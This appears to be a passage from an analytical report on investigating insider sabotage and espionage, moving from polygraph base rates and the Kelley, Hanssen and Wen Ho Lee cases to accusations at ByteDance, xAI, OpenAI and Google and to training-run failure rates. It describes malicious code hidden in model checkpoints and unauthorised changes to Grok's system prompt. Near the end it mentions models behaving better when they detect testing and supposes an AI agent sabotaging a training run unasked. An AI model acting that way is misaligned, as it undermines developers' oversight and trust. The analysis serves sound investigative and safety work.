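The study's selection of cases also affects its findings on motive. It excluded incidents in which the main aim was money or the theft of information, which leaves revenge as the obvious remaining motive. A foreign service that wanted to corrupt an AI model might recruit a contented engineer with debts, or place someone in the company who was careful to avoid conflict, and the study is a poor guide to such people. It also covers only cases that reached the press, the courts or the Secret Service, so it omits saboteurs whom nobody suspected,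 who may well have shown the fewest signs.

Hindsight makes the pattern look stronger. Interviewers who ask about a convicted saboteur will hear about behaviour such as lateness, but no one collects the same information about the saboteur's coworkers.

Even in these 49 incidents, investigators usually relied on records rather than behaviour to identify the culprit. Machine logs helped in 70 per cent of cases and telephone records in 28 per cent. Investigators had to check those records too, because a third of the culprits had used someone else's username and password. One laid-off developer defaced his former employer's website through an ex-colleague's account. The first investigation failed to identify him, and investigators caught him only after he came back six weeks later, reset every password and falsified 4,000 prices.

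### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a good test for telling guilty people from innocent ones will mostly flag innocent people if the guilty are rare enough. The clearest worked example is the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the science for the US Department of Energy, which was using the test to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories.

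The example imagines 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. It assumes a more accurate test than the research supports, and compares two settings.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5 per cent | 4.9 per cent |

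At the sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail and 8 of them are spies, which is 0.5 per cent, or about one in 200. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds that an employee is a spy are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A spy fails the test 80 per cent of the time and an innocent person 16 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is 5. Multiplying the prior odds by 5 gives odds of 5 to 999, or about one in 200.

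Failing the test is some evidence that a person is a spy, since someone who fails is five times as likely to be one as a person chosen at random.

At the strict setting, the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. An examiner who declared everyone innocent without testing them would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

If a second test were independent of the first, failing both would raise the probability of guilt to about 2.4 per cent. In practice a second test would help less than this, because someone whose heart races under questioning will probably react the same way next time. The National Research Council also notes evidence that truthful people may react like liars when others believe they are guilty, so the test may be least fair to those already under suspicion.

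Doctors use imperfect screening tests because they usually have a more accurate test for patients who test positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the council advised agencies that use it for screening to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. The council thought the polygraph could still deter people or prompt confessions, and that it performs well above chance when the questions concern a specific incident. The Department of Energy later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

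The same arithmetic applies to a score for disgruntlement or software that flags unusual working hours. If one in five employees held a grievance (an invented figure), an AI company with 5,000 staff and one saboteur would have about 1,000 innocent people with a grievance. An employee known only to hold a grievance would have about one chance in 1,200 of being the saboteur.

### Brian Kelley and Robert Hanssen

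Investigators combine several clues, and the combination can seem much more selective than any one of them. A standard method is to list the secrets that leaked, list the people who knew each one, and see whose name keeps recurring. In the 1990s the FBI was looking for a spy who had passed American secrets to Moscow. According to Today I Found Out's *Spy Hunt*, a popular history to be treated with some caution, investigators used a table of this kind to narrow about 100 suspects to seven and then to one, the CIA officer Brian Kelley.

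Kelley had worked on several of the betrayed operations. The most important was the investigation of Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow. Somebody had warned the Russians about it, and Bloch was never charged. Kelley told CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* that only about seven people at the CIA knew of the investigation and that the FBI had ruled out the other six. He also lived a tenth of a mile from a park where the FBI had seen Russian agents. When the FBI secretly searched his house, it found a hand-drawn map of the park that he used for jogging, and mistook the marks on it for places to leave documents.

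The elimination could work only if the spy was on the list. Otherwise, crossing out names would still leave an innocent suspect. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) reports that a joint FBI and CIA team listed 40 CIA employees with access to operations lost in 1985 and 1986, but made no comparable list for the FBI, where the spy worked. An earlier FBI task force had found that the bureau's poor document controls made it impossible to tell which of its own staff had known about two betrayed sources. The task force investigated none of them and reported that there was no evidence of a spy in the FBI.

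Access lists can also mislead when more than one person is leaking. The *Hanssen Affidavit*, the FBI's sworn statement when it arrested the real spy, says that he and the CIA officer Aldrich Ames had both betrayed three of the same sources. Investigators who assume that one person caused every loss may clear each culprit because he didn't know some of the secrets the other leaked.

Once the FBI had settled on Kelley as its suspect, it counted evidence of his innocence against him. He passed a polygraph, and investigators concluded that he was a spy skilled enough to beat it. An agent posing as a Russian then came to his door and offered to help him flee. Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning, and investigators took the report as proof that he had seen through the trick. This reasoning breaks a basic rule of probability. If passing a test makes someone look more guilty, failing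 it has to make him look less guilty, and nobody would have accepted a failed polygraph as evidence of Kelley's innocence.

The inspector general called the initial choice of Kelley as a suspect understandable. The investigators kept pursuing him partly because his behaviour was ambiguous and partly because they believed an "objective and scientific process" had identified him. Some senior managers doubted the case against him, but the FBI sent prosecutors a 70-page report written as if there were no doubt. CBS News found that about eight of the 25 or so investigators believed Kelley. If those eight were sure he was innocent, averaging all the investigators' opinions would have given a probability of guilt no higher than about 68 per cent, even if the other 17 were certain he was guilty.

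The CIA suspended Kelley for about 18 months, and agents told his family and colleagues that he was a Russian spy. Evidence from Moscow cleared him. The FBI paid a Russian intelligence officer $7 million for material from the spy's file, according to the author Pete Earley. It included a tape of the spy talking to his Soviet contact, and an FBI employee recognised the voice of Robert Hanssen, an agent at the bureau. A plastic bag in the file also had Hanssen's fingerprints on it. The Russians had made and kept this material for their own purposes, so the FBI's suspicion of Kelley could not have influenced it. Agents arrested Hanssen in February 2001 just after he had left a package for the Russians, and he pleaded guilty that July.

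Hanssen would have looked low-risk on many insider profiles. He was a married father of six who went to Mass every day, spoke against communism and had no problem with drink, drugs or gambling. But he also searched the FBI's case system for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages of documents. Nobody checked the records of those searches, although the inspector general thought they would have marked him as worth investigating. Few honest employees would run such searches, so their likelihood ratio would have been far higher than that of anything in his personality.

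David Szady, who ran the investigation, defended it by saying that the leads had pointed to the CIA and that the FBI could not examine every employee's finances. He also argued that an expensive home improvement, or even hacking into a supervisor's computer, as Hanssen had done, would not by itself have shown that anyone was a spy. This is a fair point about base rates, but it also means that living near a park was weak evidence.

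### Wen Ho Lee

The investigators in Kelley's case at least knew which secrets someone had betrayed. Those who investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, looked for a culprit before establishing what had leaked or where it had come from.

In 1995 American analysts began to suspect that China had stolen information about the W88, a compact nuclear warhead designed at Los Alamos. The Department of Energy searched for people who had worked with such information and had travelled to China or dealt with Chinese scientists. In 1996 it told the FBI that Wen Ho Lee was the only person it had found with opportunity, motivation and access.

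The Department of Energy had some reasons to investigate Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. In 1982 he had telephoned another scientist who was under investigation for passing secrets to China, and in 1994 a senior Chinese weapons scientist had greeted him warmly at Los Alamos. But the department had concentrated on Los Alamos, although many people at other laboratories, in the armed forces and at contractors had also had information about the W88 warhead. Selecting people by their contacts with China also made scientists of Chinese descent more likely to appear on the list of suspects, whether or not anyone intended that. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at the laboratory, said Lee's ethnicity was a major reason he was chosen. Notra Trulock, who ran the department's intelligence office, denied it.

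In 1999 the senators Fred Thompson and Joseph Lieberman criticised both the Energy Department's narrow focus and the FBI's willingness to adopt it. The Department of Justice's *Final Report of the Attorney General's Review Team* (2000), directed by the prosecutor Randy Bellows, went further. It concluded that the inquiry had gone wrong from "its very first moments", and that Energy Department staff had made significant misrepresentations to the FBI at the start. The FBI then spent about three years investigating the suspect the Energy Department had given it, when it should have checked how the department had chosen him.

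Lee had broken the rules, though in a way nobody had been looking for. After the laboratory dismissed him in March 1999, investigators examined his computer files and found he had copied large amounts of nuclear weapons data to an unsecured system and to portable tapes. Prosecutors charged him with 59 felonies. According to Fox News' *Justice Department Releases Report on Wen Ho Lee Probe*, he spent nine months in solitary confinement, denied giving anything to China and was never charged with spying. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling the data, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge apologised to him for how the government had held him before trial.

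The tapes show that Lee was careless or worse with secret data, but they don't support the original suspicion that he had something to do with the W88. Investigators who examine one person closely for years have a good chance of finding some violation, and they can't tell how unusual it is unless they examine that person's colleagues just as closely. Investigators also missed the copying while it was happening, because nobody checked Lee's computer.

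### The Sony hack

On 24 November 2014, malware wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures, and hackers began to publish the studio's films, emails and personnel records. On 19 December, the FBI blamed North Korea. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating the country's leader, and North Korea had condemned the film that summer.

Some private analysts thought a former employee was more likely. The hackers' first message to executives demanded money and did not mention the film, and their malware contained working passwords and the names of Sony's servers. The security firm Norse searched the leaked personnel files for people Sony had laid off that spring. It kept those with technical skills, then looked for angry posts and contacts with hackers. This produced about six suspects, including a former employee who had spent ten years at the company.

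That person fitted the pattern in the Secret Service and CERT study almost perfectly, but Norse had searched for that pattern in a large company that had just laid people off. Norse would probably have found someone similar even if no employee had been involved, so the match was very weak evidence of an insider. The passwords were also very weak evidence, because an outsider who had spent weeks inside the network could have collected them.

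The FBI instead cited similarities between the malware and code from earlier attacks that it attributed to North Korea, including one on South Korean banks and broadcasters in 2013. It also cited network addresses linked to the country. Critics reasonably replied that hackers reuse one another's code and route attacks through other people's machines. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. That would explain the government's confidence, but outsiders couldn't check it.

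More evidence emerged in September 2018, when American prosecutors unsealed a complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer they accuse of working for the North Korean government. They had used about 100 search warrants to obtain records from email and social media companies. According to the complaint, people using connected accounts from North Korean IP addresses researched Sony's staff and sent malicious links to people at Sony and at a cinema chain that planned to show the film. Prosecutors charged two more men in 2021. North Korea denies involvement and says Park does not exist, and none of the three has stood trial.

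The account records, which came from companies with no stake in Sony's dispute, connect particular people to steps in the attack. Nobody has published anything comparable about the former employee. An insider could still have helped the hackers, but the deceptive messages explain how they could have got in without one. The FBI's conclusion now has much better support than Norse's.

### Using behaviour to order the enquiries

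Behavioural evidence is more useful once other evidence has reduced the number of suspects. Suppose door records and a cloud provider's logs leave six engineers who could have corrupted a model, and one of them must have done it. Each starts with a probability of about 17 per cent of being the saboteur. Investigators then learn that only one of the six has a grievance. If 85 per cent of saboteurs and 20 per cent of innocent staff have grievances, the probability that she is the saboteur rises to about 82 per cent.

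The same grievance that meant one chance in 1,200 when the whole company was considered now seems almost enough to fire her. But the result depends on the invented figure of 20 per cent for the share of innocent staff who are aggrieved. If the share is 60 per cent, the probability that she is the culprit is 43 per cent. If the culprit is a recruited spy, who may be no angrier than anyone else, her probability stays at 17 per cent. And if the logs missed someone who had stolen a password, all six suspects may be innocent.

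The grievance therefore justifies checking her records first, but not checking only hers. Starting with one person does little harm if investigators do it quietly and then examine the other five in the same way. Shaw and Sellers recommend their model for much the same purpose, as a way to decide where investigators should spend their time. The danger is that investigators never examine anyone else, as happened with Lee. Before they begin, they could write down what result would clear her, which would make it harder to treat a passed test as a sign of cunning.

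Investigators should give more weight to actions connected with the offence than to character. Few innocent engineers would copy the access logs the night before the logs disappeared, but many drink, sulk or have relatives abroad. The list of suspects should include the people running the inquiry and anyone else with the same access, since the FBI lost years by leaving its own staff off its list.

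AI agents are a partial exception, because investigators can measure how often innocent ones behave suspiciously. If an agent suspected of sabotage had opened a file it didn't need, engineers could run the same model on 1,000 harmless tasks and count how often it opened unneeded files. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial tests and continuous monitoring for models with sensitive access, and the records from these could supply the comparison group that studies of human saboteurs lack. The count would be less reliable if the model could tell it was being tested and behaved better as a result.

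## How accusations against staff of AI developers have held up

Since 2024, ByteDance, xAI, OpenAI and Google have each accused current or former staff of serious misconduct. Only the accusation against a Google engineer has led to a trial.

### ByteDance and Tian Keyu

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 without announcing it. In October, anonymous posts on Chinese social media claimed that he had sabotaged the training of the company's AI models, disrupting work on more than 8,000 chips and costing tens of millions of dollars. On 19 October, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with a research team's training runs, but called the figures seriously exaggerated. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models.

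The next month, ByteDance sued Tian Keyu, a graduate student at Peking University, in a Beijing district court, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. The company alleged that in June and July 2024 he had written and altered code to attack his team's training runs because he was unhappy with how the team allocated computing resources. It said he had repeatedly denied this since his dismissal.

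Anonymous writers posted a much more detailed description on GitHub. They alleged that Tian had hidden malicious code in checkpoint files, changed settings to spoil colleagues' experiments, and attended the meetings where the team tried to find the cause of the problems. Hiding code in checkpoints is technically plausible, because some checkpoint formats can carry commands that run when somebody loads the file. It would also make the culprit harder to identify, since the commands would run under the user account of whichever colleague loaded the file. But readers can't tell who the writers were or how they knew what they claimed.

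Chinese media reported messages attributed to Tian in which he said that he had left ByteDance after finishing a research paper and that someone else had exploited the flaw. This conflicts with ByteDance's claim that he was an intern until August. Payment records or his university's paperwork could show whether he was still working there in June and July. If he was, that would undermine his reported denial, but it would not prove that he wrote the code.

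In December 2024, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave one of its best paper awards to research on image generation with Tian as first author. An anonymous open letter urged the organisers to reconsider. The award has no bearing on the accusation, because the judges were assessing the paper.

No judgment in ByteDance's lawsuit appears to be public. The court may have ruled, or the parties may have settled, without an announcement. So far, the public has only the company's accusation, Tian's reported denial and anonymous claims. ByteDance's admission that it suffered an attack is fairly credible, since the admission was embarrassing. Its identification of Tian is harder to assess, because the company has not published the logs.

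### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has twice blamed staff for changing the instructions given to its chatbot, Grok. These instructions, called a system prompt, are text that the model receives before each conversation.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He described the person as a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and said Musk had not been involved. xAI removed the instruction.

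On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing the company's usual review of changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review, and monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

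Outsiders could confirm some of this. In February, users obtained the text of the instruction, and xAI acknowledged that it was real. In May, thousands of people could see Grok's strange replies, which are what one would expect if somebody had added an instruction on the subject. Grok also told some users that its creators had instructed it to discuss the topic, but this is weak evidence because chatbots often give false explanations of their own behaviour.

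Nobody outside xAI could check who had made either change, or whether a manager had asked for it. Both changes suited Musk, who had posted about white genocide in South Africa. An employee might have acted alone to please him, or somebody senior may have approved the change and disowned it later. Musk's views fit either explanation, so they don't help much in choosing between them. xAI's records of changes to its code should show which account made each one and who, if anyone, approved it. An independent examiner could have checked xAI's version of events against those records without publishing the employee's name.

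Publishing the prompts makes a bad instruction easier to notice, but readers still have to trust that the published text is the one Grok receives. Publishing them also doesn't reveal who made the May change.

It is unclear whether either change was sabotage. Babuschkin said the first was a misguided attempt to help, and xAI gave no motive for the second. When Grok praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed an update to its code and published some of the instructions responsible, without accusing an employee. The public learned more about how that failure happened than it had from either of the earlier explanations.

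### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the charge as using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

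The room had no camera around 28 September, when investigators think someone placed the recorder there. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, other cameras showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times that month, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him entering on 5 October and looking behind the television. At about the same time, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag left in another room and found Alfozan's wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

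The complaint also describes a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's spouse, which shared several identifiers with his own. According to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*, somebody used this account between 24 and 30 September to ask how to build, hide and encrypt a recorder. On 27 and 28 September, the questions referred to the MAC address (a number that identifies a piece of network hardware) of the device that OpenAI later found.

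The footage from outside the room is the weakest of this evidence, because anyone who worked nearby might pass the door a dozen times a month. The questions about the recorder's MAC address are much stronger evidence, because a person with no connection to the recorder would have had no reason to know the number, and the questions came before anyone at OpenAI had found the device. Prosecutors still have to show that Alfozan typed them. The footage from 5 October helps, because it shows a person rather than an account, and few innocent people would enter a room they weren't allowed to use and look behind that particular television.

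Most of this evidence came from OpenAI, which recorded the video and opened the bag. If the chatbot was ChatGPT, OpenAI also held the record of the questions. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask who handled the bag before the FBI received it.

Prosecutors say they have since found evidence that OpenAI did not supply. In November they told the court that Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September. Some of the files had AI-generated transcripts, and he had allegedly sorted them by date and renamed them by content. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) reports these details, though its headline presents him as guilty before his trial. The files will be the best evidence against him if prosecutors can authenticate them, because OpenAI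 would have had little opportunity to plant them on his computer.

The length of the recordings also seems inconsistent with the timeline. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of the Financial Times' reporting, says prosecutors found more than 160 hours of audio made with a crude device in a conference room. A recorder installed on 28 September and discovered two days later could have made only about 48 hours. Either it had been in place for longer, or other recorders made much of the audio. The October indictment doesn't resolve this, since it covers the interception of conversations about OpenAI's business from about 28 September to 5 October.

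His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. According to the prosecutor Nick Parker, only dozens of the 540 recordings on one of his devices captured OpenAI meetings. That may count slightly in his favour, since somebody who recorded everything would also have many irrelevant files. But curiosity wouldn't explain why anyone hid a recorder in a room used by executives. It also wouldn't be a complete defence, because the charge requires deliberate interception, not an intention to spy for anyone. Federal law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in, so the trial may depend on which meetings he attended. Prosecutors say he recorded many that he neither attended nor had any right to attend.

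### Did OpenAI's models identify him?

OpenAI said it had used its models "to understand the device and where it had come from" and so identified the employee who planted it (ABC News, *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026). It hasn't explained what the models did. They might have analysed the recorder's software, searched company records for its MAC address, or merely summarised what human investigators had found. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed the claim. OpenAI sells these models, so it has a commercial reason to advertise their usefulness in investigations.

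If the video, the questions about the MAC address and the recordings are genuine, it makes little difference to the prosecution's case whether a model or a security guard first flagged Alfozan. The models' role would matter more if OpenAI had used them to search the private conversations of thousands of people, or if they had flagged other suspects whom nobody investigated.

OpenAI's response also shows that suspending people early can prevent a company from gathering evidence. A low probability of guilt can justify cutting off someone's access, but if OpenAI had kept Alfozan out of the building on 30 September, it would not have obtained the footage from 5 October. Waiting gave a possible spy at least five more days inside the company. That risk may have been acceptable because OpenAI had already found the recorder and could watch the room, but a company that suspected somebody of corrupting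 a model would take a greater risk by waiting.

### Was Saudi Arabia behind it?

Much of the publicity has concerned Alfozan's alleged links to Saudi Arabia, which the charge does not address. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), prosecutors told the court in October that he had often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. He was due to begin parental leave on 12 October and had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia. After his arrest, a Saudi military official allegedly booked and paid for his family's flight.

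Prosecutors also say he used one of OpenAI's internal tools to look for details of its meetings with Saudi officials and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. In August and September he was in contact with people from the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, who attended a round table that Alfozan hosted.

These contacts show that he had links to the Saudi government, but not that the government told him to record anything. Antena 3 reports that he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and a regular in circles that connect Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia. Such a person would probably know Saudi officials and receive job offers from them whether or not he was spying. The searches about particular meetings are more suspicious, though somebody planning to work in Saudi AI might also want to know what OpenAI was doing in the country. The payment for his family's flight came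 after his arrest, and a government might pay for such a flight to help a citizen in trouble.

The day after OpenAI's accusation became public, IANS's *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder* noted that the complaint did not establish that the Saudi government had directed Alfozan. In November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he was a spy or a foreign agent, or that he had stolen trade secrets. Parker later said they had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Both statements can be true, because having a secret document is not by itself trade-secret theft, but they leave it unclear whether more charges will follow.

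Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October, finding a significant risk that Alfozan would flee. On 24 November he agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Neither ruling was about whether Alfozan had planted the recorder. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

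If a jury convicts him of the present charge, it will have decided that he intercepted the conversations, but it won't have decided whether anyone asked him to.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI had found the recorder the day before, but has not suggested a connection. The company said the researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. In its statements, OpenAI has not accused them of sabotage or spying.

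The three published an open letter a week later. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied leaking information for an article about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor. They said they did not believe they had exceeded their mandate in dealing with outsiders, and that they had coordinated those contacts with board members and senior executives. Wang said she had told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email. Balesni claimed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to CBS News.

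OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It did not describe this further breach in its full statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI also denied dismissing the three researchers for raising safety concerns, and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

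The dispute is partly about whether the researchers were authorised to do what they did. They accept that they communicated with outsiders, so identifying them is only a small part of the problem. An examiner would need to know what they shared, which rules applied at the time and whether somebody senior had approved it. OpenAI says many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations, so contact alone can't have been the offence. The researchers say they followed the working norms of the time. The case for dismissal would be weaker if those norms were unclear or if OpenAI tolerated the same conduct from other staff.

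OpenAI's denial of retaliation doesn't help settle this, because a company would deny it whether it had fired people for a genuine breach or for being inconvenient. The researchers also had a reason to leave damaging facts out of their letter. But they cannot answer OpenAI's charge in public without knowing exactly what it refers to. The charge is close to what Eichensehr, writing about governments, calls a "trust us" attribution.

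Privacy is a good reason not to publish an employee's messages, but both sides could still agree to a confidential review. The reviewer could compare the researchers' messages with the written policy, check the record of who opened the email and ask the executives what they had approved. No outsider appears to have done this. In most of the United States, OpenAI could dismiss the researchers without proving anything, so the dismissals are little evidence that its accusation is true.

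### What the records proved about Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, worked on the software and computing systems used to train AI models. In March 2024 prosecutors charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They later added more charges, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

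Ding had copied text from confidential files into a notes program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. This helped him avoid the software Google used to detect employees taking its files. But Google still had records of the uploads, most of which took place between May 2022 and May 2023, and investigators could match them with the documents the FBI found in his account. Other documents connected him to two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded while working for Google.

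According to the indictment, another employee used Ding's badge to enter his office building in California on three days in December 2023, when Ding was in China. Google's door records made it look as if he was at work. Google discovered the deception when it checked video from the entrance.

The door system correctly recorded Ding's badge opening the door, but Ding was in China and someone else was carrying it. Investigators who assumed he had the badge could have wrongly placed him at the scene of a crime committed in the building on one of those days, or accepted a false alibi for a crime committed in China. Door records can help investigators check computer logs, but an employee can lend a badge as easily as a password.

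Prosecutors did not rely on the badge to prove the theft, and it wasn't needed to explain how the files had reached Ding's account. At trial, his lawyer argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because Google had made them available to thousands of employees. The jury rejected this argument, which concerned whether Google had protected its information rather than who had copied it.

Even Ding's conviction doesn't establish that the Chinese government directed the theft, although The Indian Express, summarising the conviction, describes the theft as "on behalf of China". Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a state-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he said he would help China develop its computing infrastructure.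 The application is evidence that he hoped to benefit China, but it doesn't show that Chinese officials told him to take the files.

His lawyer's point about wide access may come up again. The Indian Express also reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many of its projects, because the company kept most of the code in one shared repository. Access to that repository would therefore do little to single out a suspect. OpenAI replies that it keeps its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls.

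Account records are limited evidence at OpenAI too. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, including the shared code repository. They reported the break-in to OpenAI, which took steps to prevent similar attacks. An attacker who did not report it could have left records that seemed to implicate those employees.

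### Comparing the cases

The cases concern different kinds of misconduct, and only ByteDance has clearly alleged sabotage.

| Case | Alleged act | Who has examined the evidence | Answer from the accused | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian Keyu, ByteDance | Sabotage of training runs | ByteDance; it is unclear what the court has examined | Reportedly denies it and blames somebody else | No published judgment found |
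| Grok's instructions, February 2025 | Unauthorised change, supposedly meant to help | xAI; users saw the instruction itself | xAI did not name the employee | xAI reversed the change; nobody outside has confirmed who made it |
| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Unauthorised change, possibly sabotage | xAI; users saw the effects | xAI accused nobody by name | Culprit and motive unknown |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Secret recording; no espionage charge | OpenAI, the FBI and a grand jury, which heard only the prosecution's side | Pleads not guilty; his lawyers call him an over-curious tinkerer | Judge granted bail; trial due on 20 January 2027 |
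| Wang, Korbak and Balesni, OpenAI | Mishandling of information, including alleged disclosure to outsiders | OpenAI | Deny misconduct and say they coordinated with senior people | Dismissed; no independent finding |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage | Google, the FBI and a trial jury | Argued that the documents were not trade secrets | Convicted in January 2026 |

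These six accusations can't show how often AI companies accuse the right person. Companies can keep an incident quiet, as ByteDance did until the rumours spread, and prosecutors tend to take the cases with the best evidence. Ding was convicted almost two years after his arrest, so the lack of a verdict against Alfozan doesn't yet weaken the accusation against him.

The evidence is strongest in the cases of theft and secret recording, possibly because people who take information usually keep a copy, which the police can look for in places the employer doesn't control. The police found Google's documents in Ding's cloud account, and prosecutors say they found recordings of OpenAI's meetings on Alfozan's computer. A saboteur doesn't need to keep anything, so most of the evidence of damage to a training run may be in the company's own systems. Investigators also have to establish first that the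 damage was deliberate.

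## Can sabotage of a training run be told from an ordinary failure?

Sabotage of a training run is hard to establish because large runs often fail without an attacker. Most signs of sabotage, such as a crash, a corrupt checkpoint or a model that gets worse at a task, can also have ordinary causes.

### How often training runs fail without an attacker

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, gives the most detailed public count of interruptions to a training run. Meta trained the largest model on about 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do the calculations, and the job stopped 466 times over 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for maintenance or updates. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs, 72 to GPU memory, 54 to software bugs and 35 to network switches and cables. Altogether,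 it attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

A large cluster can fail often even when each part is very reliable. *MCCL* (2026), which describes software that lets GPUs exchange data, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first network link failure within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 links gives 26 minutes.

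Smaller jobs fail too. Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, on 992 GPUs and recorded more than 40 interruptions in two weeks. Failures consumed 56 per cent of the total time, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). *Unicron* (2024) reports that 43.4 per cent of the most demanding jobs on Alibaba's cloud service ended abnormally. *L4* (2025), which examined 428 failure reports from one cloud platform, describes diagnosing failures as slow and labour-intensive.

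A crash alerts the engineers, but other faults let the job continue. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that network problems slow 40 to 50 per cent of large training jobs, by 15 to 35 per cent on average. A defective chip can also return wrong answers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it was training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Such errors can have the same effect on a model as errors that somebody inserted.

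Ordinary faults can resemble human behaviour. Meta noticed that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, because midday heat affected the GPUs. An investigator who saw the daily pattern without knowing about the heat might have suspected someone who worked regular hours.

These counts don't give a base rate for sabotage. Meta's list of causes has no category for it, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work, so staff had little reason to ask whether any were deliberate. If somebody had disguised sabotage as a software bug, Meta would probably have counted it as one. ByteDance has confirmed that an intern interfered with its training runs, but one known case doesn't show how common such cases are.

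### Four explanations for one damaged run

Imagine that a company's new model starts getting worse at writing code partway through training. Shortly before the decline, somebody used the account of an engineer, Elena, to change the training code. There are at least four explanations:

- a fault or an honest mistake, which could be a bug in the change or a defective chip that had nothing to do with it
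- sabotage by Elena
- sabotage by an outsider who had stolen access to her account
- sabotage by an AI agent that was working under her account and that nobody had told to do it.

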